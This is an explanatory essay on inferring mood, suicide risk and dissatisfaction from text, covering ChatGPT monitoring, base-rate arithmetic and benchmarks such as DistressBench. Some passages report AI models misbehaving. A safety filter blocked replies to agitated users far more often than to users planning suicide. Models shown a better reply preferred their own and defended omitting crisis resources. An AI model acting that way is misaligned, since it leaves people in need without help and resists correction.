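*Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives of Adolescents* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used written answers from 97 people aged 14 to 18, collected in 7,680 momentary surveys. Across the whole group, models accounted for 11 to 38 per cent of the variation in negative emotions. When the researchers scored the same models separately for each participant, the averages fell to between 6 and 11 per cent. The group figure is higher partly because it also reflects how well a model distinguishes teenagers who are generally unhappy from those who are not. Individual results for negative mood ranged from 0 to 41 per cent, so the text was quite informative about some participants and useless for others.

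The clues also differed from person to person. One teenager felt worse when writing about family, another when writing about the past. Models fitted to one person at a time made smaller errors but accounted for no more of the variation. Fisher and colleagues report a significant correlation between predicted and actual emotion for more than 90 per cent of participants, but this was under the best of several models for each person, which tends to inflate the result.

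The highest figures come from a competition that used people's written answers to "How are you feeling?". In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to estimate the writers' own ratings of how pleasant their feelings were and how activated they felt. The estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.67 for pleasantness and 0.55 for activation, on a score that combines differences between people with changes within each person. About half of the answers were lists of feeling words, so a high score mostly shows that GPT-5 can convert a description of a feeling into a number.

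The competition also asked entrants to predict how a person's ratings would change by their next entry. Hryhoryeva and colleagues did best when they left the text out and used only previous ratings and a representation of each user. The last rating helps because it shows where a person is on the scale, and someone at the top can only stay there or go down.

| What people produced | What the correlation compares | Correlation |
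|---|---|---|
| Ordinary typing on a phone, scored by word counts | Changes within a person | Up to 0.10 |
| One-minute diaries, scored by six language models | Changes within a person | 0.28 on average, up to 0.43 |
| Short recordings about thoughts and feelings | Mixed | 0.36 for contentment |
| Answers to "How are you feeling?", scored by GPT-5 | Mixed | 0.67 for pleasantness |

The best results have therefore improved for text in which people describe their feelings or their day. A within-person correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation, three times the best figure from 2022, though the comparison is loose because the newer questionnaire was longer and covered a whole day. None of the four newer tests used ordinary, unprompted typing. A current model would probably do better than word counts on such typing, since it can handle typos and negation, but it can't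 detect a feeling that the writer left out.

A new tool may also measure something different under the same name. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, language-model scores and word counts for the same daily texts correlated at 0.63 for positive emotion but only 0.08 for anxiety. A company that switched from one method to the other could therefore record a change in anxiety when its users felt the same as before.

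### Faults in the mood ratings

A low correlation can also mean that the mood ratings are poor. Carlier and colleagues list several problems with experience sampling. Answering ten surveys a day is tiresome, and people who lose motivation may answer carelessly or untruthfully. Some prefer not to admit to unflattering feelings. Being asked to think about an emotion several times a day can also change how it develops. Munin and colleagues add that repeated ratings may become less intense.

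Participants' fatigue is easy to see in the data. Carlier and colleagues paid people according to how many surveys they completed, and the 60 participants in the analysis completed 78 per cent of the surveys. They made voice recordings after only 19 per cent of those they completed, and both recordings and use of the special keyboard declined over the two weeks. The people who dropped a task may have been the busiest or the most miserable, in which case the remaining data underrepresent those states. Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that some participants in the competition's data gave the same rating every time. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text*, Harry, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) treat this burden as a reason to ask less often and let people answer in their own words.

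How much could careless ratings hide? Psychologists use the term "reliability" for the share of variation in a measure that isn't random error. If the errors in two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

Suppose that only half of the variation in a mood slider is real, so its reliability is 0.5, and that the text score has no random error. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.25 by the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, would give a true correlation of 0.35, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation instead of 6. The best result for typed words would rise from 1 per cent to 2. Poor ratings can therefore explain some of the gap, but they would have to be almost entirely random error to explain most of it.

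The formula doesn't account for errors that the two measures share. Someone who hides sadness from colleagues may also hide it from a survey. Their cheerful messages and cheerful ratings then agree, and the correlation overstates how well the words reveal the feeling. Some philosophers also doubt how well people know their own emotions.

*Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales* provides the best evidence that words can measure mood better than ratings. Researchers randomly assigned people to procedures meant to produce different moods. Scores based on the participants' descriptions of their feelings identified which procedure they had been through more accurately than a rating scale did. Random assignment gave the researchers a criterion that didn't depend on self-report, which is an advantage over the other studies. But the participants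 were again describing how they felt, so the result supports replacing a rating scale with an open question much more than it supports reading emotions from messages about something else.

### A trial in which the two measures came apart

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot makes people feel better may get different answers from the wording of their messages and from their mood ratings. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 45 university students to one of three ways of practising mindfulness for 30 days. One group used a chatbot designed around dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches people to manage their emotions. Another had the same materials with a general-purpose chatbot, and the third had a website. Forty-two students finished the study.

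Before and after practice, students picked one of five emoji, from crying to very happy, and the researchers converted each choice to a score from 0 to 10. For the two chatbot groups, a classifier also scored the sentiment of the first and last message in each session from 0 to 10.

| Average change within a session | Therapy-based chatbot | General chatbot | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
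| Sentiment of the user's text | +4.28 | +1.59 | 0.02 |
| Mood the user reported | +0.61 | +0.14 | 0.23 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two chatbots had the same effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the text improved significantly more with the therapy-based chatbot, but the difference in reported mood could easily be due to chance.

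A bad classifier probably isn't the explanation. Two people rated the tone of 68 of the messages without knowing which chatbot each came from, and the classifier's scores agreed well with theirs.

The structure of the sessions may explain part of the gap. The therapy-based chatbot asked for some context, then had the student apply a skill and gave feedback, so a student might begin by describing a problem and finish by describing a way to handle it. The later message would sound more positive even if the student felt the same. For this reason, Ye and colleagues treat the sentiment score as a measure of language, not emotional state.

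The trial doesn't rule out an improvement in mood. The two chatbot groups had only 14 and 13 people, the average mood change favoured the therapy-based chatbot, and a scale of five emoji can't register a small change. But a developer who looked only at the text would have seen an improvement of more than four points out of ten, while the students reported an improvement of less than one.

### Averages over thousands of people

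The strongest evidence that mood can be read from text comes from whole populations. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2022) used data from the website of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. For 20 days in November 2020, a survey under every article asked readers whether their mood on the previous day had been good or bad, and collected 268,128 answers. The researchers compared the daily share of good moods with the average sentiment of several hundred thousand posts in the site's forum.

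The correlation was 0.93, so the text accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in the daily figures. The text also tracked changes from one day to the next. Posts by Austrian Twitter users gave a correlation of 0.63 in a preregistered analysis. The correlation rose to 0.90 in a later analysis that included accounts with more followers and allowed for a one-day delay.

This result calls for some caution because it covers only twenty days, and the researchers averaged the text over three-day windows, which smooths out noise. The choice of method also mattered. On the newspaper's forum, a count of negative words had almost no correlation with the survey (0.03), possibly because people complained in Austrian dialect words that weren't on the list. Still, 0.93 is far higher than any correlation in the studies of individuals.

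Averaging explains how both results can be true. Take some invented numbers. Suppose people's moods typically differ from the average by 10 points, and a text score equals a person's mood plus a random error of typically 40 points. (Both figures are standard deviations.) For individuals, the correlation between score and mood is

10 / √(10² + 40²) = 0.24,

which is about the best that Carlier and colleagues found. Now average the scores of 10,000 people. Some errors are too high and others too low, so they mostly cancel. The typical error of an average shrinks by the square root of the number of people, here from 40 points to 0.4. If the population's average mood moves by 1 point from day to day, the correlation between the daily averages is

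1 / √(1² + 0.4²) = 0.93.

The detector is still as inaccurate for each person as it was before. Treating the 0.93 as its accuracy for one user would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a relationship between group averages also holds for individuals. Pellert and colleagues couldn't have tested the individual relationship, because the survey was anonymous and many of those who answered may never have posted in the forum. They acknowledge that the measurements may be noisy for individual people and posts.

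Averaging sentiment across people, like taking a majority vote among readers, removes only errors that differ from person to person. If everyone writes "Happy New Year" on 1 January, the average sentiment rises whether or not anyone is happier. A company that counts frustrated phrases across all its users, as Anthropic does for its coding tool, has a similar problem if new slang changes how people complain.

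Averaging many messages from one user is less helpful. It reduces random error but keeps any error that comes from the user's style, so someone who always writes curtly will look annoyed however many messages the system collects. It also blurs changes in mood, and an assistant that has just received "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code" needs to know how the user feels now. A month of messages might give a fair idea of how someone usually feels, and Ringwald and colleagues' models were better at telling people apart than at following one person from day to day.

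## Detecting distress and suicide risk in ChatGPT conversations

Preventing a suicide requires identifying the individual who needs help, which averages over thousands of people can't do. OpenAI tries to identify such individuals through automated monitoring of ChatGPT conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of warning sign were in October 2025.

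| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

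OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so if the share is still 0.15 per cent, that would now be 1.8 million people a week. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, but its February and May 2026 posts on distress don't update them, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15 per cent figure in August.

These figures describe what people write, so the 0.15 per cent excludes users who plan a suicide but never mention it, and may include users whose dark jokes read as plans.

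### How often a flag is right

OpenAI compares detecting distress and suicide risk to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its post doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, so the error rates below are assumptions.

Suppose that 0.15 per cent of 1.2 billion weekly users really are at risk, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The results would be as follows.

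| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.6 million | 12 million |
| Not flagged | 0.2 million | 1,186 million |

Only about 12 per cent of the flags are correct because the base rate is so low. Perfect sensitivity would raise that to only 13 per cent. Raising specificity to 99.9 per cent would cut the false flags to 1.2 million and make about 57 per cent of flags correct.

Lowering a classifier's threshold usually catches more people at risk but also wrongly flags more people who are not. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have, the usual reason was that a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was, and that OpenAI was adjusting its thresholds. If lowering the threshold raised sensitivity from 80 to 90 per cent but reduced specificity from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the classifier would find another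 180,000 people at risk each week and wrongly flag another 10.8 million, or 60 for each extra person found.

### If 0.15 per cent is the share of users flagged

The calculation so far treats OpenAI's estimate as the true rate, but the estimate depends on detection, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the post whether it corrected for the detector's mistakes. If 0.15 per cent is the share of users the system flagged, it includes users flagged by mistake and leaves out those the system missed.

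The flagged share has two parts, the true cases caught and the non-cases flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

OpenAI's reported share of flagged users, 0.15 per cent, limits how low the detector's specificity can be. With a specificity of 99 per cent, false flags alone would cover about 1 per cent of users, nearly seven times the reported share. Specificity must therefore be at least 99.85 per cent. Above that limit, small differences in specificity greatly change the proportion of flags that are false.

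| Assumed specificity | Assumed sensitivity | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 90% | 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.06% |
| 99.95% | 90% | 0.11% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 0.16% |
| 99.99% | 50% | 0.28% |

In the second row, the detector flags 1.8 million people a week and only a third of them are at risk. In the last row, the number of people at risk is nearly twice the number flagged, because the detector misses half the cases. So the published figure could be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which without knowing the error rates to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

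Measuring specificity that precisely would be very hard. A detector with 99.9 per cent specificity wrongly flags one non-case in 1,000, and one with 99.99 per cent wrongly flags one in 10,000, so telling the two apart would take many thousands of reliably labelled conversations. If labellers mislabelled even 1 per cent of conversations, their mistakes would outnumber the detector's.

### How OpenAI has checked its classifiers

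*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's emotion classifiers in unusual detail. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how people use ChatGPT for emotional reasons and how that use relates to their well-being. The study didn't test OpenAI's suicide detector, but checking the emotion classifiers' results posed a similar problem.

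The researchers built 25 classifiers, each of which used a language model to answer a question such as whether the user was seeking emotional support. Five broad classifiers looked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 looked for more specific cues and ran only if a related broad classifier had returned "yes". In the prompt, the researchers instructed the model to disregard fiction that the user wanted help writing, and allowed it to answer "no" when a message was too short to judge. For example, the model might well answer "no" to "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code" because the message is so short.

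The classifiers ran on more than 3 million conversations, with no human reading them. Emotional use was concentrated among a few users. Of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

The study also included a randomised trial, in which 981 people completed 28 days of daily use. The researchers assigned each person to text or one of two voice personalities, and to a type of conversation topic. People who spent more time using ChatGPT socialised less by the end and reported more emotional dependence on it. The trial can't show that heavy use caused this, because participants chose how long to spend beyond the daily minimum, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use it more. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

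Phang and colleagues checked the classifiers mainly by testing each one on a small set of internal example conversations and comparing its results with survey answers from about 400 users. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, as well as the specific ones for affection and seeking support. In the trial, people who reported more loneliness at the start also triggered the classifiers more often, but the researchers found no similar pattern for people who started with more emotional dependence or problematic use.

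This is a modest version of the validation that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and only some of the expected correlations appeared. The results suggest that the classifiers pick up real differences between groups of users, but they don't show how often a single flag is right. Phang and colleagues present the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of conversation, and accept that the classifiers will sometimes misclassify individual conversations.

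They also found that longer conversations were more prone to false positives, a bias that matters for any system that monitors people over time. In the trial, they counted a conversation as positive if any message in it triggered the classifier, so every additional message was another chance for an error. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false positive is then about 10 per cent in a conversation of 10 messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63 per cent in one of 100.

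Their correction asks how likely a random sample of K messages from the conversation would be to include a positive one. If m of the N messages are positive, the score is

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With one positive message in 100 and a sample of 10, the conversation scores 0.1 instead of 1. The heaviest users' scores fell somewhat after this correction, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

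The same arithmetic applies to a count of users per week. If someone sends 50 messages and one false flag is enough to count them, a specificity of 99.9 per cent per user requires a specificity of about 99.998 per cent per message. Heavy users are therefore the most likely to be falsely flagged, and they may also be the most likely to need help.

OpenAI has also had clinicians check its work, but the published checks cover only ChatGPT's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired replies from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

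That agreement is weaker than it sounds. Assuming clinicians rated 30 per cent of replies undesirable, they would agree 58 per cent of the time by chance, and the reported range would correspond to a kappa of only 0.31 to 0.45. The clinicians also rated replies, while the detector is meant to identify users in danger. They could agree completely on the best reply to a message without knowing whether its writer was in danger.

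### Why outcomes rarely settle a flag

A natural way to check a suicide detector would be to look at what happened to the people it flagged, just as a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained.

The detector's flags are hard to verify partly because it looks for suicidal thoughts or plans, and most people who have them don't attempt suicide in the following days. If, to use an invented figure, one in 1,000 correctly flagged people attempted suicide in a given week, anyone who counted only attempts would mistake the other 999 for false alarms.

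Responding to a flag can also change the outcome the flag is meant to predict. Suppose ChatGPT gives someone a helpline number, they call it, and they are alive a month later. The response may have saved them, or they may never have been in danger. A company could try to separate these possibilities by randomly withholding the response from some flagged users, but that would be hard to defend if it believed the response might save lives. Comparing two kinds of supportive reply would be easier to justify, but it would show which reply works better, not which flags were right.

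OpenAI usually doesn't learn what happened to the user. Someone who stops typing after a crisis message may have phoned a friend, fallen asleep, taken offence or gone on to harm themselves. Missed cases are even harder to find because nothing in the company's records marks them.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025, had told ChatGPT that she was suicidal. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, her family, best friend and therapist did not know. In the months before her death, Rottenberg told her parents about poor sleep and anxiety and, around Thanksgiving, used the word "depression". Her parents thought her job search explained the anxiety. Her conversations with ChatGPT, which used a therapist persona called Harry, ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Her friend found them on her laptop months after her death.

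Even a good system would probably have missed the danger if it had read only what Rottenberg told her family, but she had stated it in the ChatGPT log. ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line, but NPR reports that it's unclear whether she contacted it. So even with a full transcript and a known outcome, nobody can say whether she ignored the one recorded intervention or tried it and it failed.

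### What OpenAI does with a flag

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in early September that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and OpenAI had found that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

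By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the router. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router worked one message at a time, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that this is much broader than acute distress. Most people who write about emotional topics such as grief, a divorce or an argument with a sister aren't in crisis.

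Subscribers objected, some angrily. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater". Their main objection is to the lack of choice and notice, and it would apply even if the detector never made a mistake. Users who don't know the system has reclassified them also can't report errors, so OpenAI loses one of the few ways it could learn about false flags. The complaints don't show how often the router was wrong.

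OpenAI soon changed where it sent sensitive messages. According to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), those from people who had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting would go to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster. On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

In May 2026 OpenAI added two more measures. One is safety summaries, short notes that carry information about earlier warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the summaries improved safe responses by 39 per cent in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several conversations. The summaries scored 4.34 out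 of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and an error can affect how ChatGPT treats a later, harmless request. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the other measure, which lets adults nominate a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert.

1. Automated monitoring detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
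2. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. Trained staff review the situation, ideally within an hour.
4. If they also see a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message that self-harm came up and a suggestion to check in. The message contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

OpenAI acknowledges that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". The design suits a detector that is often wrong, because the most intrusive step comes last and depends on a second opinion. If human reviewers examined all 13.6 million flags in the first example, confirming 90 per cent of the correct ones and dismissing 90 per cent of the false ones, 55 per cent of the confirmed flags would be correct, compared with 12 per cent of flags before review.

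But reviewing that many flags at five minutes each would take about 28,000 full-time staff. OpenAI has to send reviewers a far smaller selection, and even that may be too much. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Reviewers may recognise a novel or a joke that the classifier wrongly flagged, but they see much the same text as it does and can't see what the user left out.

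The alerts can also fail to arrive. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts have had a similar system since 2025, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the safeguards didn't notify parents as intended. The adult version protects only people who have named a contact, and someone who is hiding their distress from everyone they know, as Rottenberg was, may not want to name one.

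### Recognising a crisis and referring someone to help

Detecting distress is only useful if a helpful response follows. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published by TIME in October 2026, describes research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help. The research appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI that tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm.

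Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, they also edited and added to a language model's draft list of things a good reply should do, and weighted each item by importance. A panel of three language models then judged by majority vote whether each reply met each item. On a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with individual clinicians more (a kappa of 0.73) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64).

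The median model earned 71.4 per cent of the available weight and the best earned 88.4 per cent. Models did much better at avoiding harm than at taking active steps to help.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
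| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

In 35.3 per cent of the crises it fully recognised, the model missed at least one of the resources or safety steps that the clinicians had asked for. The typical failure was incomplete or generic advice, not the lack of any referral. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5 per cent offered some route to human help and 77 per cent named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5 per cent offered no such route, which is about 2 per cent of all fully recognised crises. In another 12.5 per cent, the model had mentioned help earlier but left it out of its final reply.

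The claim that models are good at spotting distress also needs qualification, because every conversation in the test involved a crisis. A model that treated every user as suicidal would have lost no points, so the test provides some evidence about sensitivity but none about specificity. Recognition is also hard to score. Clinicians agreed less on this item than on any other, partly because they hadn't settled whether a reply has to name the distress or can just respond to it appropriately.

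Less obvious cases seem harder. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, in which six major models took part in clinician-designed role plays. Most of the models' answers to suicide-related prompts avoided dangerous content, but they struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Most of the longer conversations in *DistressBench* had only three user messages.

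A result from Rein and colleagues shows how a system can go wrong by responding to visible emotion instead of danger. A safety filter made one model return no reply in 7.5 per cent of conversations overall. The rate was 34.2 per cent when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8 per cent when the conversation was about planning a suicide.

Better detection wouldn't fix most of the missed items. When the researchers showed models their own reply next to one that met the missed criterion, the models could usually tell which one met it, but still preferred their own. They often argued that they had been right to leave out the resource. Some of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about how much intervention a situation calls for, which Rein and colleagues treat as an open clinical question. The scoring also favours long replies and assumes that the user is in the United States.

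### Acting on weak evidence

The case for responding to a doubtful flag rests on the unequal costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is at risk, B the average benefit of responding to someone who is, and C the average cost of responding to someone who isn't. A response does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

If 12 per cent of flags are right, sending a crisis message is justified when the benefit of a needed message is at least about 7.4 times the harm of an unneeded one. As in OpenAI's rope example, an unneeded message does very little harm compared with a death, so sending one can be justified even when the detector is wrong seven times out of eight. Requiring most flags to be right before ChatGPT mentions a helpline is therefore too strict. Some laws now also require this kind of detection.

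But B is the value of a life multiplied by the chance that the response saves it, and the evidence on that chance is poor. Rottenberg received the number for the 988 crisis line and still died. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care. Suppose, as another invented figure, that one in 10,000 crisis messages sent to people at risk prevents a death. At 12 per cent precision, the system would then send about 74,000 unneeded messages for each life saved.

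Many people would accept that many false alarms if each one only added a line of text. It's much less clear that they would accept 74,000 unneeded alerts to parents or friends, which reveal something private and may frighten the recipient. The argument that a missed case does more harm than a false alarm therefore supports a mild response on weak evidence, but more intrusive responses need stronger evidence. Switching models falls somewhere between these. It does little harm if the other model answers just as well, but the subscribers who complained had chosen their model for a reason. Withholding information can hinder a nurse or a novelist with an ordinary reason for asking.

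False alarms could also make distress harder to detect. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that chatbots appeal to people partly because they are always available and don't judge. If users come to expect that a sad message will bring a lecture, a different model or a call from a parent, some may stop writing such messages. The number of flags would fall, which would look like progress in OpenAI's estimates even though these users would be harder to find. But a system that never encourages users to turn to other people may keep their trust and still leave them to face the danger alone. Reiley believes that confiding in the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to the people around her.

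## Detecting dissatisfaction, and what a complaint proves

Users are dissatisfied with a reply far more often than they are in danger, so the base rate is less extreme. But few users report their dissatisfaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of conversations between 372 professional developers and a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 0.6 per cent of turns.

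A company can also look for dissatisfaction in what the user types next. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the tone of messages that developers sent after a reply. It rated about 7 per cent of turns negative and about 1 per cent positive. The model often classed pasted error messages as negative, so the researchers added a step that separated the developer's own words from the error log. On a sample of messages, the ratings matched the researchers' labels 75 per cent of the time. Tone was significantly associated with developers' thumbs ratings, but only 32 messages had both a clear tone and a thumbs rating, which is too few to show how often the two agree.

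### Predicting users' own labels

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested detectors against labels from the users themselves. They took real ChatGPT conversations from the dataset behind *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (2023), in which people had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The English part contained 107 dialogues and 824 user messages. Saito and colleagues labelled a message "dissatisfied" if it directly followed a reply the user had marked, and 147 messages (17.8 per cent) received that label. The label therefore records what the user thought of the reply, whether or not the next message expressed it.

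Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a detector ranks messages. The researcher sorts messages from highest score to lowest, moves a cut-off down the list, and calculates recall and precision (here, the share of messages above the cut-off that are really dissatisfied) at each position. The area is roughly the average precision as the detector finds more of the dissatisfied messages.

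Suppose two of ten messages express dissatisfaction, and the detector ranks them second and eighth. Precision is 1/2 with the cut-off at rank two and 2/8 with the cut-off at rank eight, so the average precision is 0.375. A perfect detector would rank the two messages first and second and score 1. In a large set, a detector that ranked messages at random would have a precision close to the base rate at every cut-off, so chance level here is 17.8 per cent rather than 50.

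| What the detector read | GPT-5.1 | BERT-small | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reply | 20.3% | 32.0% | 26.2% |
| The user's next message | 25.9% | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| The reply and the next message | 19.9% | 33.0% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous and next messages | 23.7% | 33.2% | 32.8% |

GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, had no training for this task. BERT-small is a small language model that Saito and colleagues trained on part of the data. The anomaly detector looks for unusual messages.

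The best score, about 33 per cent, means roughly one flag in three was right on average, compared with fewer than one in five by chance. That is a real but weak signal. The dataset is small, and scores varied by up to 7 points between random splits. The score may also underestimate GPT-5.1's ability, because the prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer, which gives only a crude ranking.

BERT-small detected dissatisfaction almost as well from the assistant's reply alone as from the user's message. It may have learned less about how disappointed people write than about which replies tend to disappoint them.

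GPT-5.1 did worse when it could also read the reply. In one case, ChatGPT had explained how to write a search function, and the user then typed only "displaySearchResults(results)", the name of another function. This user wasn't dissatisfied and had probably moved on to the next piece of code, but GPT-5.1 appears to have mistaken the change of topic for dissatisfaction. Dissatisfied users do sometimes change the subject, so the change could have been a clue.

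The anomaly detector improved when it could compare a message with the user's previous one. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches, received one and answered "SHORTER". The word is ambiguous by itself, but after the earlier request it looks like a complaint about length. The dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect this way averaged 10 words, compared with 28 for those that were easy to detect with or without the earlier message. "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code" is about as short, and detecting it would probably also require the previous message. The benefit didn't appear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, although those samples had only 6 to 26 dialogues each.

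Some dissatisfaction can't be detected from the user's next message. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, marked the reply as dissatisfying, and then typed "5 more", which a satisfied user could also have typed. Saito and colleagues found nearly identical messages after both satisfying and dissatisfying replies, and no detector can separate those by their wording.

Whole conversations seem easier to judge. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, tested whether software could predict which of two conversations had received the higher satisfaction rating. A language model that read the transcripts was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding measures of timing, repetition and drift from the user's goal raised this to 80 per cent. Such predictions could help a company compare two versions of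 a product, but they come too late to help an assistant decide how to answer the latest message.

### Repairing a reply with the user's feedback

An assistant may not need to detect dissatisfaction if the user has explained what is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether such explanations help a model improve its reply. They extracted negative feedback from real conversations and kept only what would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, that feedback would be excluded, because the recipe wasn't wrong for other people. Gemini 3 Flash did the sorting and judged that 47.9 per cent of the feedback qualified. A human annotator agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of these judgments.

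Two models then revised 1,000 of the original replies, once with the feedback and once without. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision resolved the issue.

| Model that revised the reply | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

The gains are large, but the test favours revisions made with the feedback. On real conversations, "resolved" means that the revision did what the feedback asked, which is easier for a model that has read it. If the user was mistaken, a revision that adopted the mistake could count as a success. The verdicts are also weakly supported. When humans checked 63 of the real cases, agreement was low (kappa = 0.24).

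A second experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues gives firmer evidence. They had a model plant errors in answers to 500 hard questions, many of them about code or mathematics. Some errors were omissions, such as dropping the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts, so that it deletes every account. Because the researchers knew what was wrong, it was much easier to judge whether a repair had succeeded, and kappa rose to 0.81. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86 per cent of the errors unaided and 96 per cent with simulated feedback that explained the fix.

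Even a bare "Wrong" raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. But nearly every complaint in this experiment was true, because the researchers had corrupted the answers beforehand. The result shows how useful a true complaint can be, but not how often complaints are true in real use.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that automated judges often missed the improvement. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared two revisions of a real reply by the large model, it preferred the one made without feedback in 55 per cent of cases and the one made with feedback in 32 per cent. Even when only the revision made with feedback had repaired the reply, the judge chose it 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. For planted errors, the figures were 55 and 81 per cent.

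The judge could recognise the errors in a simpler test, preferring the original answer at least 96 per cent of the time when the other version differed only by the planted error. Two full revisions also differ in layout, tone and length, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gives these too much weight. A company that relied on such a judge could wrongly decide that user feedback wasn't worth collecting.

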